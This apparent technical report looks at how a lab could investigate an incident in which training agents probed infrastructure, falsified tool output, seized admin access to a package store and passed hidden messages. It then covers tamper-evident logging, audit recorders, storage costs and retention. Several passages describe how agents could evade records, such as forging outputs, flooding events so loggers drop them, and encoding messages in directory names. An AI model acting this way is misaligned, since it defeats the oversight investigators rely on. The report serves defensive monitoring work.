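These findings make it plausible that training encouraged the July behaviour. However, the published chart of infrastructure probing covers only part of one training run, and OpenAI does not say how it chose that part. The chart of serious communication uses an enlarged scale, which suggests that such cases were rare even after the rise. OpenAI had also improved its search to find the kinds of behaviour seen in July, so the results are weaker evidence about other kinds.

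### Why a rising rate does not identify the cause

Probing became more common after it earned rewards. This is consistent with the rewards causing the increase, but the pattern could have other explanations.

Probing may show up in a larger share of runs simply because runs have become longer. If an agent has the same 0.1% chance of starting to probe at every step, about 5% of 50-step runs will include probing, compared with 18% of 200-step runs. OpenAI did find that agents with more reasoning tokens were more likely to join the message board.

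Probing may also have risen because the tasks changed, if later training included more tasks with broken tools or no intended solution. In ExploitGym, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

Agents can influence one another without any change in their weights. Later agents could find and copy notes in a shared service, so misbehaviour could spread even among identical models. Rewarding another behaviour, such as persistence, could also have made probing more likely.

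OpenAI ran preliminary experiments on a new version of ExploitGym that measures attacks on surrounding infrastructure. Such attacks could fall to less than 1% of their usual rate when the model ran with the instructions and agent program that OpenAI uses in its products. This is good evidence that the setting matters, but it does not show where the tendency came from. OpenAI does not name the model it tested.

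### Testing the training explanation

Comparing checkpoints would show whether changes in the weights had made the model probe more. A lab would take checkpoints from several points in training and give each the same tasks, tools and token limit, with an empty package store and the same monitor. If later checkpoints still probed more, the difference could not be due to longer runs, harder tasks or other agents' notes. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 2% in the share of runs with probing between two checkpoints, the lab would need about 2,300 runs of each.

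The lab cannot tell from this comparison which reward was responsible, because thousands of updates may separate the two checkpoints. It would have to retrain to find out. The Decoder reports that METR's proposal for root-cause investigations includes removing parts of the training data to see how behaviour changes, and using models to count how often similar behaviour occurred in training.

For OpenAI's case, a good experiment would start from a checkpoint saved before the rise and train three copies on the same tasks:

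- One copy trains as before.
- One leaves every run that earned a reward by probing out of its weight updates.
- One leaves out the same number of other rewarded runs, chosen at random, to show the effect of having less training data.

If probing rises in the original and random-removal copies but not in the copy trained without rewarded probing, the rewards for probing probably caused the rise. If it rises in all three, something else caused it. The lab could test OpenAI's explanation for the message boards the same way, by leaving out the tasks that used the official collaboration tool.

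The lab cannot exclude the probing runs by giving them a reward of zero, because the learner compares runs within a group and would then train the model against probing. Each copy also generates new runs after its first update, so the lab has to apply the rule for removing runs throughout training, not only to the old runs in the record. It should repeat the experiment with several random seeds, since two identical training runs can produce models that behave differently.

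A check that takes less compute repeats one weight update with and without the suspicious runs, then measures how likely each resulting model is to issue the probing commands in a fixed set of transcripts. This shows whether a reward made the commands more or less likely in that update, but not whether many such updates together produced a consistent pattern of probing.

All of these experiments need the original checkpoints, tasks and graders. Retraining also needs the optimiser's saved state, which determines how the next update changes the weights. OpenAI has kept the affected models' checkpoints in restricted storage, so it may still be able to run them in isolation, but it has not reported any such comparison or retraining.

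## Keeping records trustworthy when agents can reach the logs

Replay and retraining rely on old records, and neither method can tell whether those records are right. In July, OpenAI's agents falsified tool output and gained administrator access to the package store whose contents investigators later used as evidence. A record can fail in four ways, which need different defences:

| Failure | Example | Defence |
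|---|---|---|
| The logger misses an event | A busy machine drops records of file accesses | Sequence numbers, and a second recorder that the same action has to pass |
| The logger records a false event | An agent makes a program return invented output | A record of the same action from a system the agent does not control |
| Someone changes an entry later | An intruder replaces one filename with another | Hash chains, secret keys and signatures, checked against a digest held elsewhere |
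| Someone deletes an entry | An intruder removes the last hour of a log | The same checks reveal the loss, but only a protected copy can restore the entry |

Agent programs usually write to a plain log file that a malicious tool can overwrite, according to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026). Nian and colleagues surveyed approaches to auditing agents and found only two that protected their records against undetected changes.

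### Hash chains

A cryptographic hash function turns a text of any length into a short digest. Changing one letter of the text gives a completely different digest, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same one. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a system for sealing the records of agent runs, credits Haber and Stornetta with first linking digests into a chain, as a way of dating documents. In a log, the digest of entry *i* is

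*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ entryᵢ),

where *H* is the hash function, ‖ joins two pieces of text, and *h*₀ is a fixed starting value. Each digest therefore depends on every entry up to that point.

Suppose an intruder edits the second entry of a four-entry log to hide that run 42 read a file of keys. The digests in this example are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Entry | Original text | Stored digest | Text after the edit | Recomputed digest |
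|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Run 42 starts | 3f1a | Run 42 starts | 3f1a |
| 2 | Run 42 reads *keys.txt* | 91c4 | Run 42 reads *notes.txt* | d07e |
| 3 | Run 42 opens a connection | 5be2 | Run 42 opens a connection | 18b9 |
| 4 | Run 42 ends | c60d | Run 42 ends | 7a35 |

An investigator who recomputes the digests finds the first mismatch at entry 2. Entries 3 and 4 no longer match either, although nobody changed their text, because each digest includes the one before it.

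The intruder can avoid this by replacing the last three stored digests with the recomputed ones. The log is then internally consistent, and only someone who kept the original final digest, c60d, can tell that it has changed. Removing entries from the end is even easier, since the first three entries form a valid chain without the fourth.

### Keys that protect the past

Schneier and Kelsey (1998), in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, make the chain harder to rewrite by adding a secret key that changes after every entry. The logging machine and a trusted machine elsewhere start with the same key, *A*₀. For each entry *j*, the logging machine does the following:

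1. It computes the next digest in the chain.
2. It uses the current key, *A*ⱼ, to compute a message authentication code (MAC) for that digest. A MAC is a short code that only someone with the key can produce.
3. It hashes the key to get the next one, *A*ⱼ₊₁ = *H*(*A*ⱼ).
4. It permanently erases the old key.

An intruder who takes over the machine after entry 1,000 finds only the key for entry 1,001. The hash cannot be reversed, so the intruder cannot recover the earlier keys or forge MACs for the first 1,000 entries. This protection of earlier entries is called forward security. The trusted machine still has *A*₀, so it can compute every key and check every MAC.

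Schneier and Kelsey acknowledge that after the takeover, the intruder can write anything into new entries and delete old ones. The trusted machine will detect deletions only when the logger next contacts it. They also note that an entry is exposed until the logger has erased that entry's key. Some later systems save time by changing the key less often, but this exposes more entries. If the key changes every 1,000 events and the intruder arrives just before a change, the intruder can forge nearly 1,000 earlier events, a weakness that Paccagnella, Datta and colleagues (2020) describe in *CUSTOS*.

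Forward security does little inside an agent's sandbox. It protects log entries written before a takeover, but an agent with root access has had control from the start, so there are no earlier entries to protect. It is more useful on the host machine, which an agent controls only if it breaks out of the sandbox.

MACs are also weak evidence for outsiders, because anyone who can check one has the key and could have forged it. Digital signatures avoid this by using a private key to sign and a public key to check, so an outside investigator can verify a log without being able to forge one. The company that holds the signing key could still forge one.

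### Short proofs from large logs

To prove that an early entry belongs to a hash chain, a lab has to supply data for every entry after it. A Merkle tree makes the proof much shorter by hashing entries in pairs. With four entries whose digests are *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, the tree has two more digests in the middle and a single root at the top:

*ab* = *H*(*a* ‖ *b*), *cd* = *H*(*c* ‖ *d*), root = *H*(*ab* ‖ *cd*).

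An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the tree. For entry 3, the lab supplies the entry along with the hashes *d* and *ab*. An investigator hashes the entry to get *c*, combines *c* with *d* to get *cd*, then combines *ab* with *cd* and checks the result against a root received earlier. The investigator needs no other entries and learns nothing about their contents beyond their digests.

Doubling the number of entries adds one digest to the proof. For a log of 2³⁰ entries, just over a billion, the proof contains 30 digests, or 960 bytes at 32 bytes each.

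Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, adapted the tree to a log that keeps growing. Their history tree also provides consistency proofs, which show that a newer version of the log still contains all of an older one. Suppose an investigator has the root of the first four entries, and the log now has eight. The lab supplies one digest, which covers entries 5 to 8. The investigator combines it with the old root and checks that the result equals the new root. If someone has changed entry 2 in the meantime, the lab cannot produce a digest that makes the result match. When the old version ends partway through a branch, the proof needs a few more digests but stays short.

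Crosby and Wallach's prototype needed about 3 KB of data to prove that a log of 80 million events contained a given event, where a hash chain might need 800 MB. It recorded 1,750 events a second on one processor core, or 10,500 if another machine did the signing. Those speeds would suit a package store or control plane better than a busy host, which can make hundreds of thousands of system calls a second.

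*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) reduces the work by grouping agent actions into batches, building one tree for each batch and linking the batches in a chain. The recorder adds about 512 bytes and 48 microseconds per action, so a single recorder could handle roughly 20,000 actions a second, which is plenty for tool calls. In tests it detected every edit, deletion, reordering and split history, with no false alarms. This result is expected from the mathematics, so it mainly confirms that the program works as designed.

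The recorder leaves out the agent's chain of thought, partly for privacy and partly because some model providers may forbid storing it, so a lab would have to add it.

### Who holds the latest root

If the lab holds the only copy of the latest root, anyone who controls the lab's systems can rebuild the whole tree and replace the root. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) likewise notes that when a company runs its own append-only log, outsiders still have to trust the company.

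A dishonest logger could also show one history to an outside evaluator and another to a regulator, each with valid proofs. The two would discover this only by comparing roots. Crosby and Wallach therefore assume that auditors exchange roots and that at least one is honest. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, already works this way. It now covers billions of certificates, according to *Right to History* (2026).

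A lab can deposit its roots with an evaluator, a timestamping service or a public transparency log. Bindschaedler and colleagues prefer a public blockchain when the parties have not agreed in advance whom to trust. They put the cost at $2.30 for 1,000 roots covering 100,000 events. The cost depends on the number of roots, so publishing one a minute would cost about $3.30 a day however many events the cluster logged. If a lab and an evaluator such as METR can agree on a method, an hourly message containing the latest root would be enough.

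METR's copy of the message board dates from July 20, a week after agents forged administrator access to the store. If an outside party had held hourly roots of the store's contents, METR could have tested whether the messages from before July 13 were unchanged. It would still have needed the contents themselves, because a root can be used to detect missing data but not to recover it.

Deposits also have to be frequent, because an intruder who controls the logger can rewrite anything recorded since the last one. Hourly deposits leave up to an hour of records exposed. Someone has to check the proofs too, or tampering will go undetected.

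### The interval before an event is sealed

Linux's audit system queues new events before writing them to disk, and an intruder who gains root in the meantime can change or remove them. *HARDLOG* (Ahmad, Lee and Peinado, 2022) reports that many systems wait tens of seconds before moving events somewhere safe, while an intruder may need only a few hundred milliseconds.

Sending each event to safe storage immediately would close the gap but is slow. On the fastest connection that Ahmad and colleagues tested, a machine could write about 54,000 small records per second when writing them one at a time, compared with 4.2 million in large batches. Researchers have tried several ways to avoid this slowdown.

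Custos, a system by Paccagnella, Datta and colleagues, hashes each event inside an enclave, a protected area of the processor that even the operating system cannot read. The enclave signs the hashes only when another machine requests a check, so Custos can handle about 1.09 million events a second, compared with 1,266 for an earlier enclave-based system on the same hardware. Machines in a network of 100 also checked one another and could store copies of each other's logs.

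Custos cannot protect an event until it reaches the enclave. *Logging to the Danger Zone* (Paccagnella, Liao et al., 2020) shows that an intruder can exploit this kind of delay in audit systems. The paper's system, KennyLoggings, computes a MAC in the kernel as each event happens, before the intruder can take control. It slowed applications that log heavily by 8–11%, but *Faster Yet Safer* cites a result in which system calls took 40–53% longer when many threads were active. KennyLoggings also keeps about 200,000 precomputed keys in kernel memory, which gives an intruder more secrets to steal.

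HardLog sends events to a separate storage device that accepts new entries but does not let the host change old ones. Before a program starts or permissions change, the host waits until the device has saved all earlier events. Other events reach the device within 15 milliseconds. HardLog slowed ordinary applications, which rarely start new programs, by 6.3% on average. Agents start a program with almost every command, so a host with hundreds of sandboxes would probably slow down more.

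Nitro, the newest of these systems, runs in the kernel through eBPF, so it needs no modified kernel. Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues designed it partly to fix a weakness in KennyLoggings (*Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging*, 2025). KennyLoggings stores each MAC in readable form, so an intruder could delete the latest entries and restore an older MAC that matched the remaining ones. Nitro keeps one running MAC in memory and encrypts the copies it saves, so a shortened log fails the check.

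| System | Where it protects events | Measured cost | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custos | In an enclave, after the audit system delivers them | 2–7% slowdown, 3% network overhead | An intruder may reach events first |
| KennyLoggings | In the kernel, as they happen | 8–11% slowdown for applications that log heavily | It cannot prevent deletion, and its stored MACs allow undetected cuts |
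| HardLog | On a separate device | 6.3% mean slowdown | Each machine needs a device, and some events wait up to 15 milliseconds |
| Nitro | In the kernel, as they happen | Overhead 2–10 times lower than rival systems in everyday applications | It detects deletion but cannot prevent it |

The overhead figures come from different machines and workloads, so they are only roughly comparable. All four systems protect only what the machine recorded before the intruder took over its kernel.

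Zhao and colleagues also measured how many events each logger lost under heavy load. QuickLog2, an earlier system that detects tampering, lost 90–98% of events in six of seven tests and 31% in the other. Nitro lost 0–2.2%. QuickLog2's cryptography protects only the entries it keeps, so in those six tests an investigator would have had almost nothing to work with. Before relying on a logger, a lab should therefore test it under the heaviest load the lab expects and count the missing events.

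Lost events can also look like tampering. If the logger includes an event in its running MAC and then loses it, the MAC check fails. Ahmad and colleagues report that ordinary crashes cause the same kind of false alarm. An investigator needs crash and overload records to tell these cases from deliberate deletion.

### Storage, administrators and trusted hardware

A lab also needs a copy of the log that an intruder cannot erase, because detecting a deletion does not restore the entry. Write-once drives provide one, but staff have to replace them when they fill up. Ahmad and colleagues add that a remote administrator has to read the drive through a computer that may be compromised, and has no proof that the data came from the drive.

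They also reject remote storage, but mainly because they have employees' home computers in mind. A training cluster has a fast internal network, so sending batches to a separate log server is a sensible default. As Schneier and Kelsey note, a constant, reliable connection to a trusted machine makes most of their cryptography unnecessary. Local protection then only has to cover the short time before each batch leaves the host.

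The log server needs its own administrators and its own login system. Otherwise, an agent that steals the account that manages the training cluster may also be able to delete logs. In July, OpenAI's agents read secrets that included credentials for its monitoring sensors. Machines that write to the log server should be able to add entries but not change or remove them, and no credential stored in the research environment should allow more than that. Linux can mark a local file as append-only, but an administrator with full rights on the host can remove the mark.

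Separate administration does not protect against a company that wants to change its own records. Schneier and Kelsey suggest having machines record one another's latest digests, so that changing one log would mean changing many. This works best if some of the machines belong to someone else, because a person who controls the whole cluster could change all the logs.

Trusted hardware has practical limits too. The enclaves that Custos used had 128 MB of memory, far too little to hold the logs. An intruder may also try to restart an enclave from an old saved state so that it accepts an outdated log as current. A hardware counter that only goes up can reveal this, but such counters wear out after about a million updates. At 100,000 events a second, a counter that increased once every 50 events would fail in under ten minutes, so designers have to update it sparingly. *The HitchHiker's Guide to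 High-Assurance System Observability Protection with Efficient Permission Switches* (Zhang et al., 2024) criticises earlier protected loggers for relying on too much trusted software, any part of which could contain a flaw.

An enclave also cannot verify that the events it receives happened, so it will hash and sign a false event sent by a compromised operating system.

### False and missing entries

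A correctly signed log can contain a false tool output. If an agent makes a program in its sandbox return invented text, the recorder adds that text to the chain and signs it. The signature proves only which recorder wrote the entry and that nobody has changed it since, so every later check succeeds even though the output is false.

Moving the recorder out of the agent's reach solves part of the problem. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a draft standard for agent logs, recommends that a gateway or other separate component write the entries and sign them with its own key. The agent then cannot omit a request that passes through the gateway or forge the gateway's signature. But if a program in the sandbox passes a false output to the gateway, the gateway will still record it.

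The draft also requires a log entry before certain important actions and another afterward with the result. If the second entry is missing, an investigator still knows what the agent was about to do. This would have been useful in July, when container resets erased the most recent part of some agents' transcripts.

Sequence numbers help reveal missing entries. If entry 419 follows entry 417, entry 418 is missing. Sardianos and colleagues give each monitored channel its own numbers, so the system can raise an alarm about a gap as soon as the next entry arrives. The recorder has to assign the number before the event enters any queue. If it numbers events only when writing them to disk, an event lost before then leaves no gap.

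Entries missing from the end of a log leave no visible gap. Sharif's draft addresses this by ending each session with a closing entry, which can include the total number of records. A session without a closing entry either crashed or lost the end of its log. Regular entries during quiet periods would also help, because their absence would show when recording stopped.

Numbering works only for events that reach the recorder, so an agent that uses an unmonitored route leaves no gap in the sequence. A dishonest recorder can also drop an event before numbering it. Sardianos and colleagues conclude that records from a single organisation cannot rule this out, and that investigators need another organisation's records to expose the inconsistency.

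### Comparing independent records

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) illustrates such comparisons with an invented company whose agent sends emails. Company policy requires a person to approve every external email with an attachment. The agent keeps its own log, a separate server records approvals, and the mail gateway records deliveries.

For one email, the gateway, the approval server and the agent's log agree on the recipient and attachment, and the approval came before the delivery. For another, the gateway recorded a delivery and the agent's log shows that someone clicked to confirm it in the agent's own interface, but the approval server has no matching approval. If the server's log is complete for that period, this email alone shows that the agent broke the policy. A third email also has no recorded approval, but the server lost an hour of its log, so nobody can tell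 whether the agent complied.

One reliable exception can disprove a claim about all of an agent's actions, but proving the claim takes evidence that the records cover every action. For example, if a lab says that no agent reached the internet on a certain day, a single connection in the gateway's log would disprove it. To support the claim, the lab would have to show that every route to the internet went through the gateway and that the gateway's log had no gaps.

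An investigator should compare records in both directions. Starting from the transcript and looking for each action elsewhere reveals invented actions, while starting from the gateway or service log reveals actions that the transcript leaves out. In a training cluster, some typical contradictions would be:

| Transcript | Other records | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| The agent ran a harmless command | The host sensor recorded a different program starting | The agent disguised the command, or the investigator matched the wrong process |
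| The agent made no request | The package store recorded a request from its sandbox | The transcript is incomplete, or a background process made the request |
| The agent uploaded a file | The store recorded no upload | The output was false, the upload failed, or the store lost an entry |

Each contradiction is a lead to check. Reused network addresses, clock errors and caches can produce harmless mismatches, so a lab should first measure how often these mismatches occur in ordinary runs.

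Zhao argues that a log's completeness has to be tested against a record the agent does not write. An agent program that keeps its own log could leave out an action, or invent one, and still build a valid hash chain.

Records are good checks on one another only if the same fault or intruder is unlikely to affect them all. An agent that takes over a machine may falsify both the transcript and the host log on it. A network record from separate equipment is a better check, and a log from an outside service, such as the one Hugging Face kept in July, is better still.

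## What complete records cost and how long to keep them

An investigator can compare a transcript with a host log only if the lab recorded both and still has them. Transcripts are small, but host logs can be large because one short command from an agent can trigger millions of events. Compiling the Linux kernel once, for example, takes about 27 million system calls.

### What recording does to a busy machine

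*eAudit* (Sekar, Kimm and Aich) measured how much data several recorders produce, how much they slow a machine and how many events they miss. The table combines these results with those of *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance* (Houssel, Levillain and colleagues, 2026), which tested CamFlow. The sizes come from Postmark, a test that imitates the file activity of a mail server.

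| Recorder | Bytes per event | Machine and workload | Slowdown | Events lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux audit | 850 | Two-core laptop processor; Postmark and repeated program starts | 5–8 times | None |
| Sysdig | 175 | 12-core desktop processor; seven tests | 57–65% on two tests | Over 95% in the worst case |
| CamFlow | Not measured | Virtual machine; file and network tests | 45–55% | About 95% |
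| eAudit | 17 | 12-core desktop processor; seven tests | 5.8% on average, leaving out three extreme tests | None |

A slowdown figure means little without the last column, because a recorder that drops events has less work to do. *Runtime Analysis of Whole-System Provenance* reported that CamFlow's overhead on Postmark was at most 15%. Sekar and colleagues later found that CamFlow missed about 66% of the file creations and deletions in that test.

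Losses also grow with the number of processor cores. *Auditing Frameworks Need Resource Isolation* (2023) reports a test in which one script generated events as fast as it could. Sysdig dropped 31% of them on a virtual machine with one core and 98.5% on one with 32. Linux audit dropped nearly everything once the script reached 1% of its top speed, a much worse result than in the table. An agent could therefore hide an action by first generating a flood of events, or accidentally cause another agent's records to be dropped. Giving each sandbox its own buffer would confine the loss to the sandbox that caused it.

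eAudit avoids losses mainly by writing very short records and passing them on in batches of 100. It kept up with about 17 million system calls a second. Houssel and colleagues also found no losses, while the four tools that built a provenance graph as they recorded lost 90–100% of events in most tests. A lab should therefore save the raw events first and build the graph later. eAudit does have a weakness that Houssel and colleagues find in all recorders that read system-call arguments. A program can change a filename after the recorder has read it but before the kernel uses it. Recorders attached to the kernel's security hooks resist this better.

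Recording only the sandboxes also saves work. Houssel and colleagues ran two identical containers on a 24-core machine and traced one. In the test that started many programs, attaching the recorder directly to that container added 0.45% to processor time. Recording both and discarding the unwanted events afterwards added 1.66% and doubled the number of records written.

Two recorders made for AI agents cause similarly modest slowdowns. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) measured slowdowns of 0.2–3.5% on x86 and ARM machines, though its tool covers only processes and ordinary files. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured 4.5–8.0% on three Claude Code tasks on a four-core server. Even a 5% slowdown is significant for a large cluster, because if 10,000 sandboxes were busy all the time, it would use up the capacity of about 500 of them. The actual loss would be lower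 because agents spend much of their time waiting for the model.

### A storage budget

Suppose a cluster keeps 10,000 sandboxes running, each sandbox produces 1,000 events a second, and each event takes 200 bytes. These figures are invented, but they give a starting point:

10,000 × 1,000 × 200 bytes = 2 GB a second.

That is about 173 TB a day, or 15.6 PB in 90 days.

The event rate is the hardest figure to estimate. One guide is DARPA's OpTC data, which contains 17 billion events. FKIE-CAD's *OpTC* lists data from 500 machines over six days, or about 66 events a second per machine. Majorczyk, Pilastre and Dijoud (2025) describe 1,000 machines over nine days, or about 22. Coding agents may generate events much faster. One kernel build would generate as many events as a budget of 1,000 a second allows in seven and a half hours. But in Houssel and colleagues' test, eAudit logged only about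 82 events for each run of a tiny program, so an agent running simple commands would have to start about 12 every second to reach 1,000 events a second.

The table varies the assumptions for the same 10,000 sandboxes. It assumes that immediately searchable storage costs $20 per terabyte per month, roughly what large cloud providers have charged in recent years.

| Events per second, per sandbox | Bytes per event | Per day | 90 days | Monthly cost of holding 90 days |
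|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 850 (Linux audit) | 734 TB | 66 PB | $1.3 million |
| 1,000 | 200 (first assumption) | 173 TB | 15.6 PB | $311,000 |
| 1,000 | 17 (eAudit) | 14.7 TB | 1.3 PB | $26,000 |
| 1,000 | About 6 (eAudit, compressed) | 4.9 TB | 440 TB | $8,800 |
| 66 | 17 (eAudit) | 1 TB | 87 TB | $1,700 |

The compressed row uses Sekar and colleagues' finding that gzip cut eAudit's logs to about a third of their size. Format alone changes the bill about 150-fold between the first and fourth rows, even though both formats record the same information about each system call.

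Transcripts take up far less space than host events. If METR's roughly 1,300 transcripts averaged 5 million tokens each, at 4 bytes a token, they would take up 26 GB. If each of the 10,000 sandboxes completed one run of that length a day, the transcripts would add 200 GB a day, or 18 TB in 90 days, which would cost $360 a month to store. Host events would take up over 800 times as much space in the original budget and about five times as much in the last row of the table.

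Transcripts stay this small only if the lab doesn't store the same text repeatedly. In the earlier example of a 200-step run, the final context has 100,000 tokens, but saving the full request at every step would store about 10 million. Vispute and Kadam point out the same problem in agent programs that save their complete state after each step. A proxy can avoid this duplication by storing each piece of text once and keeping a list of the pieces in each request.

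Full network captures can be larger than host logs. FKIE-CAD's *DEDALE* describes a 2025 exercise in which 55 machines produced 700 GB of system logs and 7.5 TB of network data, including complete packets, over 28 days. Flow records are a better default because they leave out packet contents. The system logs averaged about 455 MB per machine per day, or 41 MB compressed, which is much closer to the bottom of the table than the top.

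### What reduction methods remove

Compression saves space without losing events, but software usually has to unpack the data before searching it. Reduction methods remove events permanently, which also makes later searches faster.

LogGC removes the history of temporary files that only one process ever used. Removing that history cannot break a chain between two processes, and *OMNISEC* (2025) describes LogGC as removing items that do not affect later forensic analysis. But if an agent wrote a stolen password to a temporary file, read it back and deleted it, LogGC would remove the evidence of those steps. Sekar and colleagues report that LogGC has only a modest effect on its own and works better when the recorder also divides processes into units of work.

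Xu and colleagues roughly halve the data by merging repeated events. They merge two flows from *u* to *v*, at times *t*₁ and *t*₂, if nothing flows into *u* or out of *v* between those times. For example, an agent's process might read an unchanged file 500 times before producing any output. The merged record still shows that the file could have influenced the output, but not how often or when the process read it.

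NodeMerge replaces each group of files that programs always load together, such as a language's standard libraries, with one node. Savings vary widely between workloads, but it should work well for sandboxes that start from the same disk image. An agent with root access may have altered one of the libraries, so the method should not merge any file that has changed since the image was built.

Hossain and colleagues go further and remove any event that adds no new dependency, which reduces the data by a further factor of about four, or about eight in total. Suppose run C reads a password from a shared file and passes it to run B, and B later reads the file directly. B already depends on the file through C, so the method can drop B's read. An investigator would still know that the file influenced B, but might block messages from C without realising that B could open the file. *DEHYDRATOR* (2025)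 describes two versions of this approach. One keeps enough events to trace both backward and forward. The other preserves only the backward trace, so it is a poor choice for a lab that also needs to know how far the damage spread.

### Whether a reduced log still supports an investigation

According to Sekar and colleagues, Xu's method provably preserves which nodes can reach which others, and Hossain's preserves the information needed for a faithful forensic analysis. These guarantees are strong but cover only dependencies. An investigation of agents may also depend on the number of attempts, the time between two messages or the exact name of a directory.

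In *On the Forensic Validity of Approximated Audit Logs* (2020), Michael and colleagues defined several standards for what a reduced log should preserve and compared existing methods against them. Their own method, LogApprox, simplifies typical activity and leaves unusual events intact. In their tests it kept every event that identified an attack, but Sekar and colleagues note that it can also introduce false dependencies. LogApprox would be risky for a shared package store because it replaces similar filenames with a general pattern. In July, OpenAI's agents wrote their messages as directory names. If many agents did this, the names could look typical, and LogApprox could erase the messages.

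Some recent work, such as *DEHYDRATOR*, aims to store the same provenance graph in less space without discarding anything. *vCause* (2026) lets an investigator verify that the results of a trace are correct and complete. Its proofs added about 7% to the storage needed for the OpTC data, which is small compared with the savings from a compact format. A lab would do best to start with short records and ordinary compression, and apply the reduction methods only to older data.

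### How long to keep the records

How long a lab needs to keep its records depends on how late it discovers a problem. The first file an agent is known to have written to OpenAI's package store dates from April 20, exactly 90 days before the alert of July 19. If OpenAI had deleted records after 30 days, an investigator starting on July 19 would have had nothing from before June 19. The missing period would have included the first message on May 12 and the first use of the store to reach the internet on May 26. It would also have included two later steps in OpenAI's timeline, a request that reached one of the store's internal interfaces on June 12 and a two-way exchange between agents on a second copy of the store on June 17. The investigator would have seen agents take over the store on June 26 but not how they had learned to use it.

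Keeping records for 60 days would have preserved everything from May 20 onward. Keeping them for 90 days would have barely included the first file, and routine deletion would have removed it the next day unless someone had stopped the deletion. That file first appeared in OpenAI's public account on August 26, 128 days after the agent wrote it.

Companies usually discover human intruders sooner. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, reported a median of 11 days for the intrusions it investigated in 2024. But the median is a poor guide to how long to keep records, because half of the intrusions took longer to discover, and Sekar and colleagues cite several campaigns that went unnoticed for months. These times are also measured from the break-in, whereas the behaviour that matters in agents may develop gradually long before anything resembles an attack.

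A simple calculation can help with the choice. Let *p* be the yearly chance that an investigation will need records from the extra period, *V* the value of having them, and *C* the yearly cost of keeping them. Longer retention is worthwhile if

*pV* > *C*.

With compressed eAudit records at 1,000 events a second, extending retention from 30 to 90 days costs about $70,000 a year. If a lab needs the older records once in ten years, they have to be worth about $700,000 that time to cover the cost. METR's API credits alone came to about $400,000, so an incident as serious as July's would probably justify the expense. The extension is much harder to justify with the original 200-byte records, because it costs about $2.5 million a year and the records would have to be worth $25 million.

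### Moving old records to cheaper storage

Archive storage can cost about $1 per terabyte per month, but retrieving data may take hours. A lab can keep recent records in fast storage and move older ones to the archive. One reasonable schedule would be:

| Age of the record | What to keep | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 days | Everything, including all host events | Fast storage |
| 30 days to a year | Reduced host events and network flows | Archive |
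| As long as the model or its successors are in use | Transcripts, rewards, lists of runs in each weight update, selected checkpoints, and identity and control-plane logs | Archive, with an index in fast storage |

With the compressed eAudit records, the cost in the first row would be about $2,900 a month. If Xu's and Hossain's methods together still gave an eightfold reduction, the host events in the second row would cost only about $200 more. Keeping a full year of unreduced events in fast storage would cost about $36,000 a month.

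The last row covers the records that link a model's behaviour to its training. These need to be kept longest because behaviour can pass from one model to the next. Shared-service logs should also be kept in full for longer than ordinary host events, since those services may be the only way agents in different runs communicate.

### Stopping deletion when something looks wrong

An alert should automatically suspend the deletion of records, even before anyone has worked out what the alert means. Other useful triggers include an agent creating an account, a sandbox crashing and restarting, many runs ending at once, and a transcript that contradicts a host log. The hold should cover the sandbox that triggered it, related runs, and the shared services they used.

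Holds can partly make up for a short retention schedule. Under a 30-day schedule, a hold around May 26, when an OpenAI team first noticed the message board, would have saved everything back to about April 26, including the first message but not the April 20 file. A hold on June 27, when responders traced the port sweep to agents, would have saved records only back to May 28. Holds need triggers that work without human judgement, because the people who saw those early signs did not treat them as urgent.

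Logs also leave out most of what was on a sandbox's disk, such as a script the agent wrote but never ran. The host can preserve this by taking a snapshot before it destroys the sandbox. The snapshot only needs to store the differences from the original disk image, but at DeepSeek's rate of 3 million sandboxes a day, saving 100 MB from each would take 300 TB a day, more than the original budget for host events. Saving snapshots of 1% of the sandboxes would take 3 TB a day.

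That 1% should include every sandbox where a trigger fired and a random sample of the rest. Investigators need ordinary runs for comparison, and the sample might catch misbehaviour that no trigger covers. Copying memory as well could recover encryption keys and decoded messages, but at 4 GB per sandbox the same 1% would need another 120 TB a day, so memory copies make sense only for serious alerts. A system that can pause microVMs, as DeepSeek's can, already has most of what it needs to make them.

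The same rule should apply to host machines. Responders under pressure will want to wipe a compromised machine quickly, so the rebuilding tool should, by default, copy the disk before wiping it.

### Finding the relevant records

An investigator who traces back from an alert rarely has to read the whole log. AgentSight's trace of one attack, for example, came to only 37 events. Some security staff object that recording everything buries investigators in data, and they are partly right, since METR had trouble reading even its analysis agents' summaries.

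Logs from larger groups of agents are harder to review. Zheng and colleagues also monitored six coding agents working together and still had 3,153 events after linking and merging them. At the same rate per agent, the 700 agents in the July attack would leave about 370,000. No one could read that many, so the investigator would need to narrow the search by run, time and shared service.

Labels attached during recording would make this easier. AgentLoupe numbers each exchange with the model and copies that number to the files and processes it affects. In one test, an agent installed a scheduled job that opened a connection an hour later, after the agent had exited. The label on the job's script linked the job to the original request. The complete trace had only 165 entries, and Bao and colleagues have not measured how often labels are missing or wrong, so the method still needs testing on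 a busy cluster.

Recording less would shorten the search, but the lab would have to decide in advance which events will matter, and an investigator cannot recover a record the lab never kept. In April, a file that an agent left in a package store would have been an obvious candidate for deletion. If the archive is well indexed, investigators can ignore irrelevant records.

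## Privacy, trade secrets and outside access to the records

An index of provenance records that lets an investigator find one run among millions would help an intruder just as much. The records also contain information about people and companies that had nothing to do with any incident. A lab therefore has to limit who can read the records without making them useless to an investigation.

### What the records expose

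Control-plane and identity logs show which employee started each workload and when, so they document much of the staff's working day. Transcripts repeat whatever was in the task, so if a lab builds tasks from users' conversations or private code, the transcripts will contain names, email addresses and messages. Those copies remain after a user deletes the original.

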